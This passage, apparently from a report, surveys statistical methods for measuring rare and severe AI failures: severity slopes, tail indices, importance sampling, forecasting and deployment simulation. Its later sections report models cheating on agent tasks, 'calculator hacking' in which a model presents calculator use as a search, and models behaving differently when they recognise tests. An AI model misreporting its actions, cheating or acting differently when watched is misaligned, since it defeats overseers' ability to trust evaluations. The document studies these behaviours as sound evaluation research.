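log₁₀ *N*(*m*) = *a* − *bm*

Here *N*(*m*) is the number of errors that score *m* or more, and the slope *b* determines how quickly that number falls as *m* rises. If *b* is 1, it falls tenfold with each extra point of severity. A smaller *b* means severe errors make up a larger share. Wang fitted the slope only to errors above a cutoff, which a program chose separately for each model.

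Of the 210 pairs of models, 31 had error rates within five percentage points of each other but clearly different slopes (their 95% intervals did not overlap). With human-consensus scores, the number rose to 85. Wang attributes the increase to AI judges blurring the differences between severe errors.

The figure of 31 is easier to check. In a validation study, three people scored 519 answers and agreed well, but that is only about 35 answers from each of 15 models. Wang also mentions human-consensus scores for 186,521 answers, but cites an appendix that describes results from AI judges.

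### Two models with the same error rate

Wang's main example is DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B. Both have an error rate of 58.6%, but their slopes are 0.655 and 1.122. Taken at face value, one more point of severity makes errors 4.5 times as rare for DeepSeek and 13 times as rare for Ministral. Wang presents this as a human-consensus result, but the figures match a table of AI judges' scores. The same table gives the number of severe errors per million questions:

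| Model | Error rate | Slope *b* | Score 2.5 or more | Score 3 or more | Score 3.5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 58.7% | 0.655 | 11,028 | 4,261 | 501 |
| Ministral-14B | 58.6% | 1.122 | 18,291 | 4,260 | 752 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.7% | 1.001 | 25,000 | 9,750 | 500 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 59.2% | 1.052 | 10,755 | 3,252 | 250 |

These rates come from about 4,000 answers per model. DeepSeek and Ministral each gave 17 answers that scored 3 or more, so the example doesn't show a difference in severe errors. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-Next-80B have almost the same slope, yet Llama gave 39 such answers and Qwen gave 13. Someone comparing only slopes would therefore focus on DeepSeek and Ministral and miss the difference between Llama and Qwen.

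The slopes are misleading because they cover different parts of the scale. In the full results, DeepSeek's slope starts at 0.5 and includes all its mild errors, while Ministral's starts at 2.5. With a cutoff of 0.5, Ministral's slope was 0.53, lower than DeepSeek's. When Wang used the same cutoff for every model, between 22 and 38 pairs still differed at cutoffs of 1.5, 2 and 2.5, but only two did at a cutoff of 3.

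Wang's broader claim, that the error rate hides differences in severe errors, holds without the slopes, at least when AI judges score severity. A direct comparison of how many answers scored 3 or more found significant differences in 58 pairs with similar error rates, after correcting for the number of comparisons. In a check of 100 answers, the AI judges flagged every answer that a human rater considered severe, but they flagged about five times as many answers as the human did.

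### What the earthquake law failed to predict

If the law held well, developers could estimate how often rare severe errors occur by counting common mild ones. Wang tested this by fitting the slope to errors on easy questions and predicting how many answers to hard questions would score 3 or more. The prediction was within a factor of 1.5 for four models and too low for the other 17. The slopes were similar on easy and hard questions, but hard questions produced more errors at every level of severity. The results on easy questions could not be used to predict how many more.

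The finding that larger models have heavier tails also depends on the choice of cutoff. Among the 14 dense models, which use all their parameters for every word, the rank correlation between size and slope was −0.56 when each model had its own cutoff. It was +0.84 when every model had a cutoff of 1.5, which would mean that larger models have lighter tails. Wang argues that both results are real, because larger models make fewer small errors but a larger share of their remaining errors are severe. But for two of the larger models, Seed-OSS-36B and Gemma-2-27B, the program had fitted the slope to all the errors, so the negative correlation is not based only on severe ones.

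The ranking of models by slope also depends on having all nine levels. Merging them into seven reduced the correlation with the original ranking to 0.43, and merging them into five reduced it to 0.16. This is a serious weakness, because a human rater in a pilot study could reliably distinguish only six of the nine.

Human raters also sorted the errors by type. Among the mildest errors, 71% were failures to recall a fact and none were fabrications, while 39% of the most severe errors were fabrications. This difference is partly built into the scale, because only fabrications can receive its top two ratings.

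### Why a bounded scale cannot have a heavy tail

With a heavy tail, there can always be a loss many times larger than the worst so far. Scores on Wang's scale cannot exceed 4, so their tail index ξ cannot be above zero. The highest score is eight times the lowest score for an error, so the worst 1% of errors can make up at most 7.5% of the total. Under the Pareto law with α = 1.5, the worst 1% make up 22%.

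Wang accepts this, and uses "heavy-tailed" to mean that the probability of an error falls more slowly with severity than it would under an exponential distribution. A stretched exponential was the best fit to the scores of 13 models, a power law with a cutoff for four, and an ordinary exponential for four. A pure power law was not the best fit for any model.

Wang counts the 17 models whose best fit is not an exponential as heavy-tailed, but a stretched exponential can also fall faster than an exponential. Ministral's errors seem to show this faster decline. They become about twice as rare between scores of 1.5 and 2, then four to six times as rare with each further half point up to 3.5, whereas under an exponential the factor would stay the same.

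### Five checks for a difference in tails

Zhou asked whether ξ can separate models that look the same on simpler measures. Four open-weight models each continued 30,000 pieces of text from RealToxicityPrompts, a public test set, and a classifier estimated the probability that each continuation was toxic. Before the full run, Zhou set five conditions for comparing two models:

1. Their mean scores are practically equal.
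2. The averages of their worst 10% of scores are practically equal.
3. Each has at least 500 scores above the threshold.
4. A generalized Pareto distribution fits those scores.
5. The estimate of ξ stays about the same when the threshold moves slightly.

A pair that meets all five conditions counts as different only if the 95% intervals for ξ do not overlap and the estimates of ξ differ by more than 0.10.

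A pilot with 2,000 prompts showed why the sample size matters. Adding random noise to one model's input seemed to raise its ξ from 0.69 to 0.97, with each estimate based on 100 excesses. With 30,000 prompts, the estimates were 0.907 and 0.916. The generalized Pareto distribution had fitted the pilot data well, so checking the fit did not expose the problem.

The necessary sample follows from the standard error. With *k* excesses from each model, the standard error of the difference is (1 + ξ)√(2/*k*). To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference Δ at the usual 5% significance level, Δ must be about 2.8 standard errors, so:

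*k* ≥ 2 × 2.8² × (1 + ξ)²/Δ²

For Δ = 0.10 and ξ near zero, this gives the 1,570 excesses per model mentioned earlier, or 31,400 prompts if 5% of scores exceed the threshold. With ξ at 0.9, the number of excesses rises to about 5,700. Zhou's rules are stricter than the test behind this formula. In simulations with 1,500 excesses, they detected a true difference of 0.15 about 90% of the time, but detected a difference of exactly 0.10 less than half the time.

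### How the heavy tail disappeared

In the full run, initial estimates of ξ ranged from 0.91 to 1.21. A positive ξ implies a tail with no upper limit, but the classifier's scores are probabilities and can't exceed 1. The generalized Pareto distribution also failed to fit three of the four models. Zhou traced these problems to scores piling up near 1. The classifier gave a violent threat in a story, a football fan's rant and a quoted argument almost identical scores, all above 0.995. For Mistral-Nemo, the model with the most extreme scores, moving the threshold from the top 5% to the top 1% changed the estimate of ξ from 1.21 to −1.01.

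Zhou then replaced each probability *s* with its logit, ln(*s*/(1 − *s*)), which has no upper limit. A probability of 0.9 becomes 2.2, and 0.999 becomes 6.9. With the threshold at the top 1%, the distribution now fitted all four models, and the estimates of ξ were between −0.18 and zero.

With the threshold at the top 3%, one pair of models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, met the first four conditions for a real difference, and their estimates differed by 0.14. They did not meet all four at any of the other four thresholds, so the result failed the fifth condition. At the top 1%, they were the only pair with averages similar enough to compare, and their estimates differed by 0.095 with overlapping intervals.

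Zhou claims only that the test found no difference of the required size. Even that claim may be too strong, because the top 1% of 30,000 scores is only 300, below Zhou's minimum of 500. By the formula above, a test with 300 excesses can reliably detect only a difference of about 0.23 or more.

Zhou also rescored the same text by how improbable it was according to another language model, a measure with no upper limit. The generalized Pareto distribution did not fit the scores for any of the models. Some of the highest scores came from computer code and website boilerplate, which are different kinds of text rather than extreme cases of one kind.

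Wang's slopes would do badly under similar conditions. Only five of the 21 models had at least 500 errors above their cutoffs, and Mistral-Small-24B had 41. A slope needs less data than ξ, so a minimum of 500 may be too strict for it, but its dependence on the cutoff is just as damaging. The two studies are consistent on how common severe outputs are. Wang found that their frequency varies between models with similar error rates, and in Zhou's data Mistral-Nemo's mean and worst-10% average differed from the other models' by a factor of more than two. Neither study gives good evidence that the shape of the tail also varies.

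### From scores to harm

Scores can have a light tail even when the harm has a heavy tail, as earthquakes show. Magnitude is a logarithmic scale, and each additional point represents about 32 times as much energy. The number of earthquakes falls exponentially as magnitude rises, but their energy follows a Pareto distribution. If the number falls tenfold with each point, α is about 0.67, so the mean energy would be infinite if earthquakes had no maximum size.

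Suppose each point on Wang's scale similarly multiplied the harm by *k*. Up to the top of the scale, harm would follow the Pareto law with:

α = *b*/log₁₀ *k*

If the slope is 1, α is 2.1 when each point triples the harm and 1 when each point multiplies it by ten. Nobody has measured this factor, *k*, so we can't tell from the slope alone how heavy the tail of harm is.

The same problem affects the logit. If logits have an exponential tail, the odds *s*/(1 − *s*) have a Pareto tail. The light tail that Zhou describes as the true one is therefore a property only of the logits. Choosing between logits and odds would require knowing which is closer to actual harm, and a toxicity classifier does not measure that.

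Harm also depends on what people do with an output. Let *S* be the score of an error and *W* the amount at stake when someone relies on it, and suppose that harm is *S* × *W*. If *W* follows the Pareto law with minimum *m* and is independent of *S*, then for any *x* above the highest score times *m*:

P(*SW* > *x*) = E[*S*^α] × (*m*/*x*)^α

The harm has the same α as the stakes, whatever the distribution of the scores. With α = 1.5, a developer who halved every score would make large losses about 65% less common, but the tail would be just as heavy. The independence assumption could fail in either direction. People may check answers more carefully when a lot is at stake, but companies may give their most capable agents the most valuable work.

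The stakes vary widely in real cases. Trout and colleagues mention Air Canada's chatbot, which invented a refund policy in 2022 and cost the airline a few hundred dollars in damages. They also mention a lawsuit over Google's AI search feature, in which the solar company Wolf River Electric says false statements cost it contracts worth tens of millions. Both outputs were fabrications, and a scale like Wang's might give them similar scores. *RealHarm* (2025), a collection of documented failures, includes a factual error in a promotional video for Google's Bard chatbot that contributed to a $100 billion fall in the market value of its parent company, Alphabet. The error was an ordinary one, although a fall in share price is not the same as damage to users.

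Heavy tails could also come from the systems themselves. *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) shows mathematically how small random changes near a critical threshold can cause sudden jumps in a system's behavior and heavy-tailed damage. This mechanism is possible, but the result is not evidence that current systems behave this way. A simpler possible cause is a fault in a model that many companies share. Leung and colleagues treat the maximum loss from such a fault as unbounded because the number of customers keeps growing.

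### Evidence from real incidents and insurance claims

There seems to be no published estimate of ξ for monetary losses from AI. The closest work is *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026), an analysis of 1,498 incidents from MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*. For direct financial harm, 1,166 incidents (78%) are rated 1 (negligible) and only ten are rated 5 (catastrophic). Because 5 is the highest rating, the scale doesn't distinguish a loss just above the catastrophic threshold from one a thousand times larger.

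Giudici and colleagues also calculate how concentrated the ratings are for each kind of harm. They suggest that the kinds with the most concentrated ratings, led by environmental and infrastructure harm, may deserve closer attention. Their index is high when most incidents share the same rating, which in their data is usually the lowest. One of their two main concentration rankings is the exact reverse of their ranking by direct severity. A high value is not evidence of a heavy tail, and they warn that it does not by itself indicate greater severity.

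Insurance claims would be better data because they are measured in money, but few are labeled as AI losses. According to *Allianz* (2026), a press release on LiveNews.co.nz about an Allianz Commercial report, the insurer is tracking AI-related claims worth millions of euros, in cases that could cost the industry around $100 million. Examples include vehicle accidents blamed on defective AI safety systems and lawsuits by shareholders who say executives misled them about AI. The shareholder cases concern what executives said about AI, so they are weak evidence of how badly the systems fail.

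AI would not be among the top 20 causes of loss for commercial insurers on current claims data, partly because claims involving AI go into other categories, such as cyber or product liability. *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports that most insurers are not yet set up to track AI's role. The Lloyd's Market Association had no claims data for the market, so in mid-2025 it surveyed its members' opinions on possible AI losses. The cyber insurer Resilience could look for some kinds of AI loss directly, and it recorded no losses from AI-specific attacks, such as prompt injection, in the first half of 2026 (Mixides, 2026).

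Trout and colleagues see signs that the tail is getting heavier, because the largest known incidents have become more costly. But the largest loss on record tends to grow as incidents accumulate, even if the distribution never changes, which weakens this evidence. Under the Pareto law, the typical size of the largest of *n* losses is proportional to *n*^ξ. Trout and colleagues' incident index roughly quadrupled between 2023 and 2025, so with ξ = 0.8 the typical largest loss in a year would have roughly tripled anyway. They say only that AI losses could become heavy-tailed if companies make little effort to control the worst risks.

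The best reason to expect a heavy tail is probably that AI losses resemble older kinds, such as those from cyberattacks. The insurer AXA XL analyzed more than 300 cyber claims spanning a decade and found that those above $1 million accounted for 88% of the cost, according to FF News' *Large Loss Claims Account for 88% of All Its Global Cyber Losses*. That figure does not determine ξ, because a lognormal distribution could produce the same concentration.

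## Testing for failures too rare to appear in an ordinary test

By the rule of three, a tester needs about 30,000 trials without a failure to show that the failure happens in fewer than one task in 10,000. Researchers have found ways to estimate such small probabilities from far fewer trials. Most of these methods work because a language model can answer the same question differently each time.

### Asking the same question many times

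A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so it might refuse a request 999 times and comply the next time. A benchmark that asks once records only a pass or a failure. If a tester asks 1,000 times and gets three harmful answers, the estimated probability of a harmful answer to that request is 0.3%.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, Angell, Singhal and colleagues gave 313 harmful requests to five small open models. They first generated one answer per request by always using the most probable next word, then 10,000 answers per request with the usual randomness. An AI judge scored each answer from 0 to 1, and a score of 0.75 or more counted as harmful.

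| Model | Harmful answer when asked once | At least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% of requests | 99.5% of requests |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The judge's mistakes could inflate the last column. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests would appear to get a harmful answer even from a perfectly safe model. The judge is probably more accurate than that, because even if every Olmo answer it flagged were a false alarm, spread evenly across the requests, its false alarm rate would be only about one in 50,000. Unless the judge makes more mistakes on Llama's answers, false alarms can't explain most of the 74%.

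The safety ranking also depended on the number of answers per request. With few answers, Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but with 1,000 answers per request the order reversed. To see how this can happen, suppose that for 10% of requests, model F gives a harmful answer half the time, and that for 50% of requests, model G gives one 1 time in 1,000. Neither ever fails on the rest. If we send each request once, F fails on about 5% of requests and G on 0.05%. If we send each request 10,000 times, F fails at least once on 10% of requests and G on 50%.

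F still gives 100 times as many harmful answers as G, so the average probability better measures total harm when each person asks once. The share of requests that ever get a harmful answer matters more when an attacker can keep asking and needs only one success.

Repeated sampling takes a lot of compute. The study collected more than three million answers from each model, and the estimates for rare failures were still rough. Ten harmful answers in 10,000 give a 95% interval of about 0.05% to 0.18% for the rate of harmful answers.

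### Sampling from a model that fails more often

Importance sampling reduces the number of answers needed. The tester draws answers from an altered version of the model that is more prone to failure, then corrects for the alteration. Each answer gets a weight *w*, which is its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. If *h* is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one, the estimate from *k* answers is:

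(1/*k*) × (*w*₁*h*₁ + … + *w*ₖ*h*ₖ)

If the altered model gives a harmful answer 5,000 times as often as the original, each occurrence counts as 1/5,000 of one. This lower weight offsets the higher frequency, so the estimate of the original model's rate is right on average.

Suppose a model can give only three answers to a request:

| Answer | Original model | Altered model | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
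| Refusal | 99.99% | 50% | Not needed, since *h* = 0 |
| First harmful answer | 0.002% | 10% | 0.0002 |
| Second harmful answer | 0.008% | 40% | 0.0002 |

Of 1,000 answers from the altered model, about 500 will be harmful. Giving each harmful answer a weight of 0.0002 produces an estimate of 500 × 0.0002/1,000 = 0.0001, or one in 10,000, which is the true rate. The standard error is about 3% of the estimate. Ordinary sampling would need about ten million answers to be as precise.

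Real savings are much smaller, because nobody can build such a well-matched altered model. Angell and colleagues report that importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than ordinary sampling, and that 500 answers were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. To check the method, they compared its estimates with those from 10,000 answers drawn by ordinary sampling. They left out requests for which none of those answers was harmful, which excluded 82% of the requests for Olmo-3-7B. The check therefore can't confirm the lowest estimates, one of which was five in a trillion.

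The savings let them test 25 rewrites of each of 309 requests. The rewrites kept the meaning and were not designed as attacks, but some changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, the worst of the 25 rewrites raised the probability from about one in a million to 19%. A typical rewrite would change it less, but a precise probability for one wording may still be a poor guide to how the model responds when users phrase the same request differently.

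### When a few weights dominate

Importance sampling can give a badly wrong estimate if the altered model rarely produces a failure that matters. Suppose the altered model in the example gives the first harmful answer 50% of the time and the second only 0.01% of the time. The weights become 0.00004 for the first answer and 0.8 for the second.

About nine in ten samples of 1,000 answers will not include the second harmful answer, and the estimate from each will be about 0.00002, a fifth of the true probability. If a sample includes it once, the estimate will be about 0.0008, eight times the true probability. Like the average of a bank's past losses, the estimate is right on average but usually too low. A tester could not detect the underestimate from the results, because the standard error calculated from a sample without the second answer would again be only about 3%.

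Long answers make extreme weights more likely. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the weight of an answer is the product of the ratios for all its tokens. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) explains that small differences at each step can build up into a very large one. If the altered model makes every token of an answer 5% more likely, a 200-token answer becomes about 17,000 times as likely. Agents often produce thousands of tokens in a single task.

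Angell and colleagues reduce the problem by using the altered model only for the start of an answer and the original for the rest, so the later tokens don't affect the weight. They also blend the two models' probabilities. DNV similarly recommends running some robot and vehicle tests under ordinary operating conditions. If a tenth of the tests are ordinary, no weight can be higher than 10. This limit prevents the most extreme estimates, but one failure with a weight of 10 in 1,000 tests would still add one percentage point to the estimated failure rate.

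The method also requires access to the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training. Developers have this access to their own models, but outside testers usually lack it for the leading commercial ones.

### Rarer events and closed models

Yang and colleagues tried to reach much rarer events by training the altered model instead of adjusting the original while it runs. They tested the method on more than 300 events, with probabilities as low as one in a billion, for which they could calculate reliable reference values. For their most easily checked events with probabilities below one in ten million, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, with the computation for training included.

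When each estimate used 128 answers from GPT-2 Small, 95% of estimates for such events were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true value, which is close enough to distinguish one in a million from one in a billion. But the two models tested, GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter version of Gemma-2, are tiny by current standards, and the events were much simpler than an agent deleting a database.

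One advantage of the method is that it needs no initial examples of the failure. Yang and colleagues point out that the method of Angell and colleagues requires them, and that finding examples of a very rare failure may be as hard as measuring its probability. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes another approach, which makes small changes to existing outputs to search for more extreme ones. When Yang and colleagues tested this approach, it found no examples of events rarer than about one in 100,000.

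For models whose weights are private, *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates a small probability as a product of larger ones. The tester might score a batch of responses, keep the most extreme tenth, and use the prompts that produced them to generate similar prompts. New prompts are kept only if their responses meet the same cutoff. After four such stages, the remaining responses represent a probability of 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000.

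Eshra and colleagues used this method to estimate how often GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produce excessively long responses, with as few as 200 evaluations. Length is easy to score, and a response can be close to the limit without exceeding it. Many dangerous failures have no similar measure of how close a response came to failing. The prompts also come from a mathematical procedure instead of real users, and the researchers say their results are not estimates of how often the behavior occurs in deployment.

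### Forecasting from the ten highest scores

Knowing the failure probability of each query in a test of 1,000 does not tell a developer how bad the worst of 100,000 queries will be. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to forecast this. They first convert the failure probability *p* of each test query into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln *p*)

The score rises with *p* and can take any value. For each of the ten highest scores, they calculate the share of test queries that score at least that high, then fit a straight line:

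ln(share) = *a*ψ + *b*

The forecast for the worst of *n* queries comes from setting the share to 1/*n*, finding the corresponding score on the line, and converting that score back into a probability.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one in 100 has a failure probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has a failure probability of at least 10⁻⁴. On the line through these two points, each tenfold increase in queries multiplies the exponent of the failure probability by two-thirds. The worst query's forecast failure probability is therefore about 10^(−2.7) among 10,000 queries and 10^(−1.8), or one in 60, among 100,000. A tester who asked each of the original 1,000 queries once would almost certainly have seen no failures.

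Using a straight line means assuming that the scores have a tail index ξ of zero, in the terms of extreme value theory. Ten scores are far too few to estimate ξ, so the method depends on this assumption. The forecast is also sensitive to which queries are in the test.

Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on queries about dangerous chemical and biological substances, using the 2024 models Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both. They used 100 to 1,000 test queries to forecast the highest failure probability among 10,000 to 90,000 new ones. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. In a safety test, overestimates are better than underestimates. The forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a lognormal baseline, which fits a curve to all the scores instead of only the highest.

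The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. Most of these large misses probably involved tiny probabilities, since the average absolute error was less than two percentage points.

To save computing time, these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, although a model could give the same information in many other ways. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled full answers and checked them for a key term. Three-quarters of the time, they correctly forecast whether the worst query's failure probability would exceed 50%.

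They also forecast the chance of at least one failure across all the queries, which can be high even when no single query is especially risky. If each of 100,000 queries has a one-in-100,000 chance of failure, the chance that at least one fails is 63%.

Angell and colleagues later tried to improve the inputs to these forecasts by replacing the probability of one sentence with importance-sampling estimates of the probability of any harmful answer. Using 30% of their rewritten requests, they accurately predicted the worst-case risk in the other 70%. The split was random, so most original requests had rewrites in both groups, which made the test easier than predicting the risk for entirely new requests. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) offers another way to estimate the probability of rare outputs, which could make the forecasts more precise.

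*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) fine-tunes agents so that forecasts of their tail risk become more accurate. An agent that fails predictably may be easier to manage, but it is not necessarily safer.

It is still unclear whether the forecasts hold for much larger deployments. Jones and colleagues tested deployments at most 1,000 times larger than the test set, while popular chatbots handle billions of queries a day. They also drew the test and deployment queries from the same source, so they did not examine what happens when users change their behavior.

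### Replaying real conversations

Developers can make a test resemble real use by reusing real conversations. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how the company takes recent ChatGPT conversations, removes the old model's last response, and has the new model write a replacement. AI graders then count several kinds of misbehavior. After release, OpenAI repeats the measurement on real traffic to check its predictions.

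The typical prediction was off by a factor of 1.5 across about 1.3 million conversations and several models. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), the full paper, compares the predictions with results from prompts that had caused trouble before. For behaviors whose frequency changed by at least half, the simulation correctly predicted the direction 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts. For GPT-5.4, however, the simulation was no better overall than assuming that each behavior would be as common as in the previous model.

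The simulation's largest error for GPT-5.4 involved "calculator hacking", where the model uses a browser tool as a calculator but presents this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, such as tools that behave differently.

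OpenAI says that replaying conversations can't be expected to measure behaviors that occur less than once in 200,000 messages, and that developers still need targeted tests for those. The method gives realistic estimates for fairly common failures. Importance sampling gives estimates for rare failures, but on queries that the tester has chosen. To estimate how often very rare failures occur in ordinary use, a developer would have to combine the two methods, which Angell and colleagues suggest doing in future by simulating typical users' queries.

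### Failures that nobody defined or graded

Like a pass rate, these probabilities do not measure severity. The 313 requests in the study by Angell and colleagues include some for insults and some for help with fraud, and a harmful answer to either counts as one event.

The probabilities also depend on the judge recognizing each failure. Angell and colleagues warn that a sufficiently capable misaligned model could cause harm that a judge would not detect. More samples would not help, because the judge would miss the same kind of failure every time.

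A tester also cannot estimate the probability of a failure that nobody has thought to define. OpenAI tries to find such failures by having an AI system search the simulated conversations for new kinds of misbehavior. Williams and colleagues say this search would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model that introduced it. Calculator hacking was the only new kind of misbehavior they identified in the traffic they studied. But they set their threshold for detecting new behavior at about 0.003% of traffic, or one case in 33,000, so the search could easily miss a rarer and more serious failure.

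### Models that recognize tests

A model that can detect when it is being tested may behave differently in real use. This would bias every estimate in this section, and more samples would not reduce the bias. If a model cheats in 7% of test runs but 34% of real ones, a million test runs will give a very precise estimate of the 7% rate and still understate how often the model cheats in real use.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an experiment on one task that tempts an agent to cheat. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs normally, but in only 7% when told in the prompt that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behavior. The earlier Fable 5.1's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The experiment took only a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

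Models can also behave worse in tests than in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations in real use at OpenAI. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed the results substantially. Giving it the correct purpose had the opposite effect from giving it an incorrect one. This may help explain the Fable result, since the added sentence also hinted at what the benchmark measured.

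Anthropic has looked inside its models for signs that they recognize tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports the company's finding that treating the situation as a test influenced a substantive choice by Claude Mythos 5.2 in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The figure doesn't show whether those choices made the model look safer or less safe, and cheema criticizes Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of the effect. Testers can't correct the measured failure rate without that estimate.

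More realistic tests should reduce the problem. OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether conversations came from tests or real use. The model labeled 5.4% of real conversations as tests, compared with 5.1% of replayed ones and nearly 100% of those from traditional benchmarks. But replays of ordinary conversations will rarely include the unusual situations where the most severe failures are likely to occur.

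## Reporting frequency and severity together

The way testers report failures affects which system looks safest. Once they have counted a system's failures and graded the severity of each, they could publish one number, such as the expected loss, or a curve that shows how often failures of each severity occur.

### Five summaries of three systems

The hypothetical systems A, B and C from earlier show how much the summaries can differ. A fails in 1% of tasks and C in 2%, and each of their failures costs $100. B fails in 1% of tasks, and one in 100 of its failures costs $1 million. In the table, *X* is the loss on one task, which is zero if the task succeeds.

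| Summary | Formula | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | P(*X* = 0) | 99% | 99% | 98% |
| Expected loss | E[*X*] | $1 | $100.99 | $2 |
| 99.9% value at risk | Smallest *x* for which P(*X* > *x*) ≤ 0.1% | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| 99.9% expected shortfall | Average of *X* in the worst 0.1% of tasks | $100 | $100,090 | $100 |
| Exceedance curve at $100 | P(*X* ≥ $100), per million tasks | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
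| Exceedance curve at $1 million | P(*X* ≥ $1 million), per million tasks | 0 | 100 | 0 |

Value at risk misses B's million-dollar failures because they happen in only 0.01% of tasks, but expected shortfall includes them. Among the worst 0.1% of B's tasks, a tenth lose $1 million and the rest lose $100, so the expected shortfall is 0.1 × $1,000,000 + 0.9 × $100 = $100,090.

Value at risk would reveal the problem over a longer period. In a year with a million tasks, B would have about 100 severe failures. The 99.9% value at risk for its total annual loss would be about $130 million, compared with about $1 million for A. A report that gives either measure therefore has to state the period or number of tasks it covers.

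Expected shortfall at this level is the same for A and C because their worst tasks are equally bad. Expected loss differs across all three systems, but a system that loses $100.99 on every task would have the same expected loss as B.

All the other summaries can be calculated from the exceedance curve, but no single one of them is enough to reconstruct it. The curve's height just above zero is the failure rate, and the loss at which it drops to 0.1% or less is the value at risk. The area under the curve is the expected loss, which for B is 1% × $100 + 0.01% × $999,900 = $100.99. The expected shortfall is the area beyond the value at risk divided by 0.1%, plus the value at risk, which for B is $99.99/0.001 + $100 = $100,090.

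### The Princeton safety score

For *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, researchers at Princeton University tested 15 models on two benchmarks. One is τ-bench, which simulates customer service at an airline, and the other is GAIA, a set of questions that require web browsing and other tools. An AI judge, GPT-4o, read the log of each run and looked for broken rules, such as refunding the wrong amount or failing to verify a customer's identity. The safety score is:

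safety = 1 − violation rate × mean severity of the runs with a violation

A run's severity is that of its worst violation, weighted 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. The judge rates errors from 0 to 10, and the researchers convert the ratings to these three levels. The conversion is more lenient than the judge's instructions. Under those instructions, a rating of 6 to 8 is "high", with the exposure of personal data as an example, but the score counts such a violation as medium.

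Averaged over both benchmarks, the scores in Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* run from 0.77 to 1.00, and 14 of the 15 models score at least 0.90. GAIA does little to separate them. In earlier results on Princeton's *Safety on GAIA* page, all 12 models scored 0.98 or more. The airline tasks produce larger differences, as Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and the matching pages for GPT-5.5 and Claude 3 Haiku show:

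| Model | Runs with a violation | Mean severity of those runs | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 5.1% | 0.625 | 0.968 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.4% | 0.600 | 0.962 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 64.1% | 0.700 | 0.551 |

These percentages fit 78 runs per model, or three runs of each of the 26 airline tasks, although the study describes five. If 78 is right, GPT-5.5 had five runs with a violation, and their weights add up to 3. Only two combinations give that total. Either one run had a high-severity violation and four had medium ones, or two were high, one was medium and two were low. The three figures in the table don't show which, though the study also charts violations by severity level.

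A severity-weighted average can also hide rare severe failures. An agent that commits the gravest kind of violation in 1% of tasks scores 1 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.99. An agent that commits the mildest kind in 4% of tasks gets the same score, 1 − 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.99. A pass rate would be even more misleading here, because it would favor the first agent by 99% to 96%.

Real models show a less extreme version of this trade-off. In the earlier results on Princeton's *Safety on τ-bench (airline, clean)* page, three models scored 0.93. One had violations in 14% of runs, with a mean severity of 0.50, and another had violations in 12%, with a mean severity of 0.63.

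The researchers also calculate an overall reliability score by averaging an agent's scores for consistency, predictability and robustness. They leave safety out because they regard violations as "inherently a tail phenomenon" that an average would obscure. If safety were included with equal weight, a fall in the safety score from 1.00 to 0.90 would lower the overall score by only 0.025, even if the agent now committed the most severe violation in one task in ten. They prefer to treat any decline in safety as a hard constraint.

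That is a good reason, but it is also an objection to the safety score itself. Their example of a risk that averaging would hide is an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm the other 1%, yet their formula gives that agent a safety score of 0.99.

### Ranking language models by their worst answers

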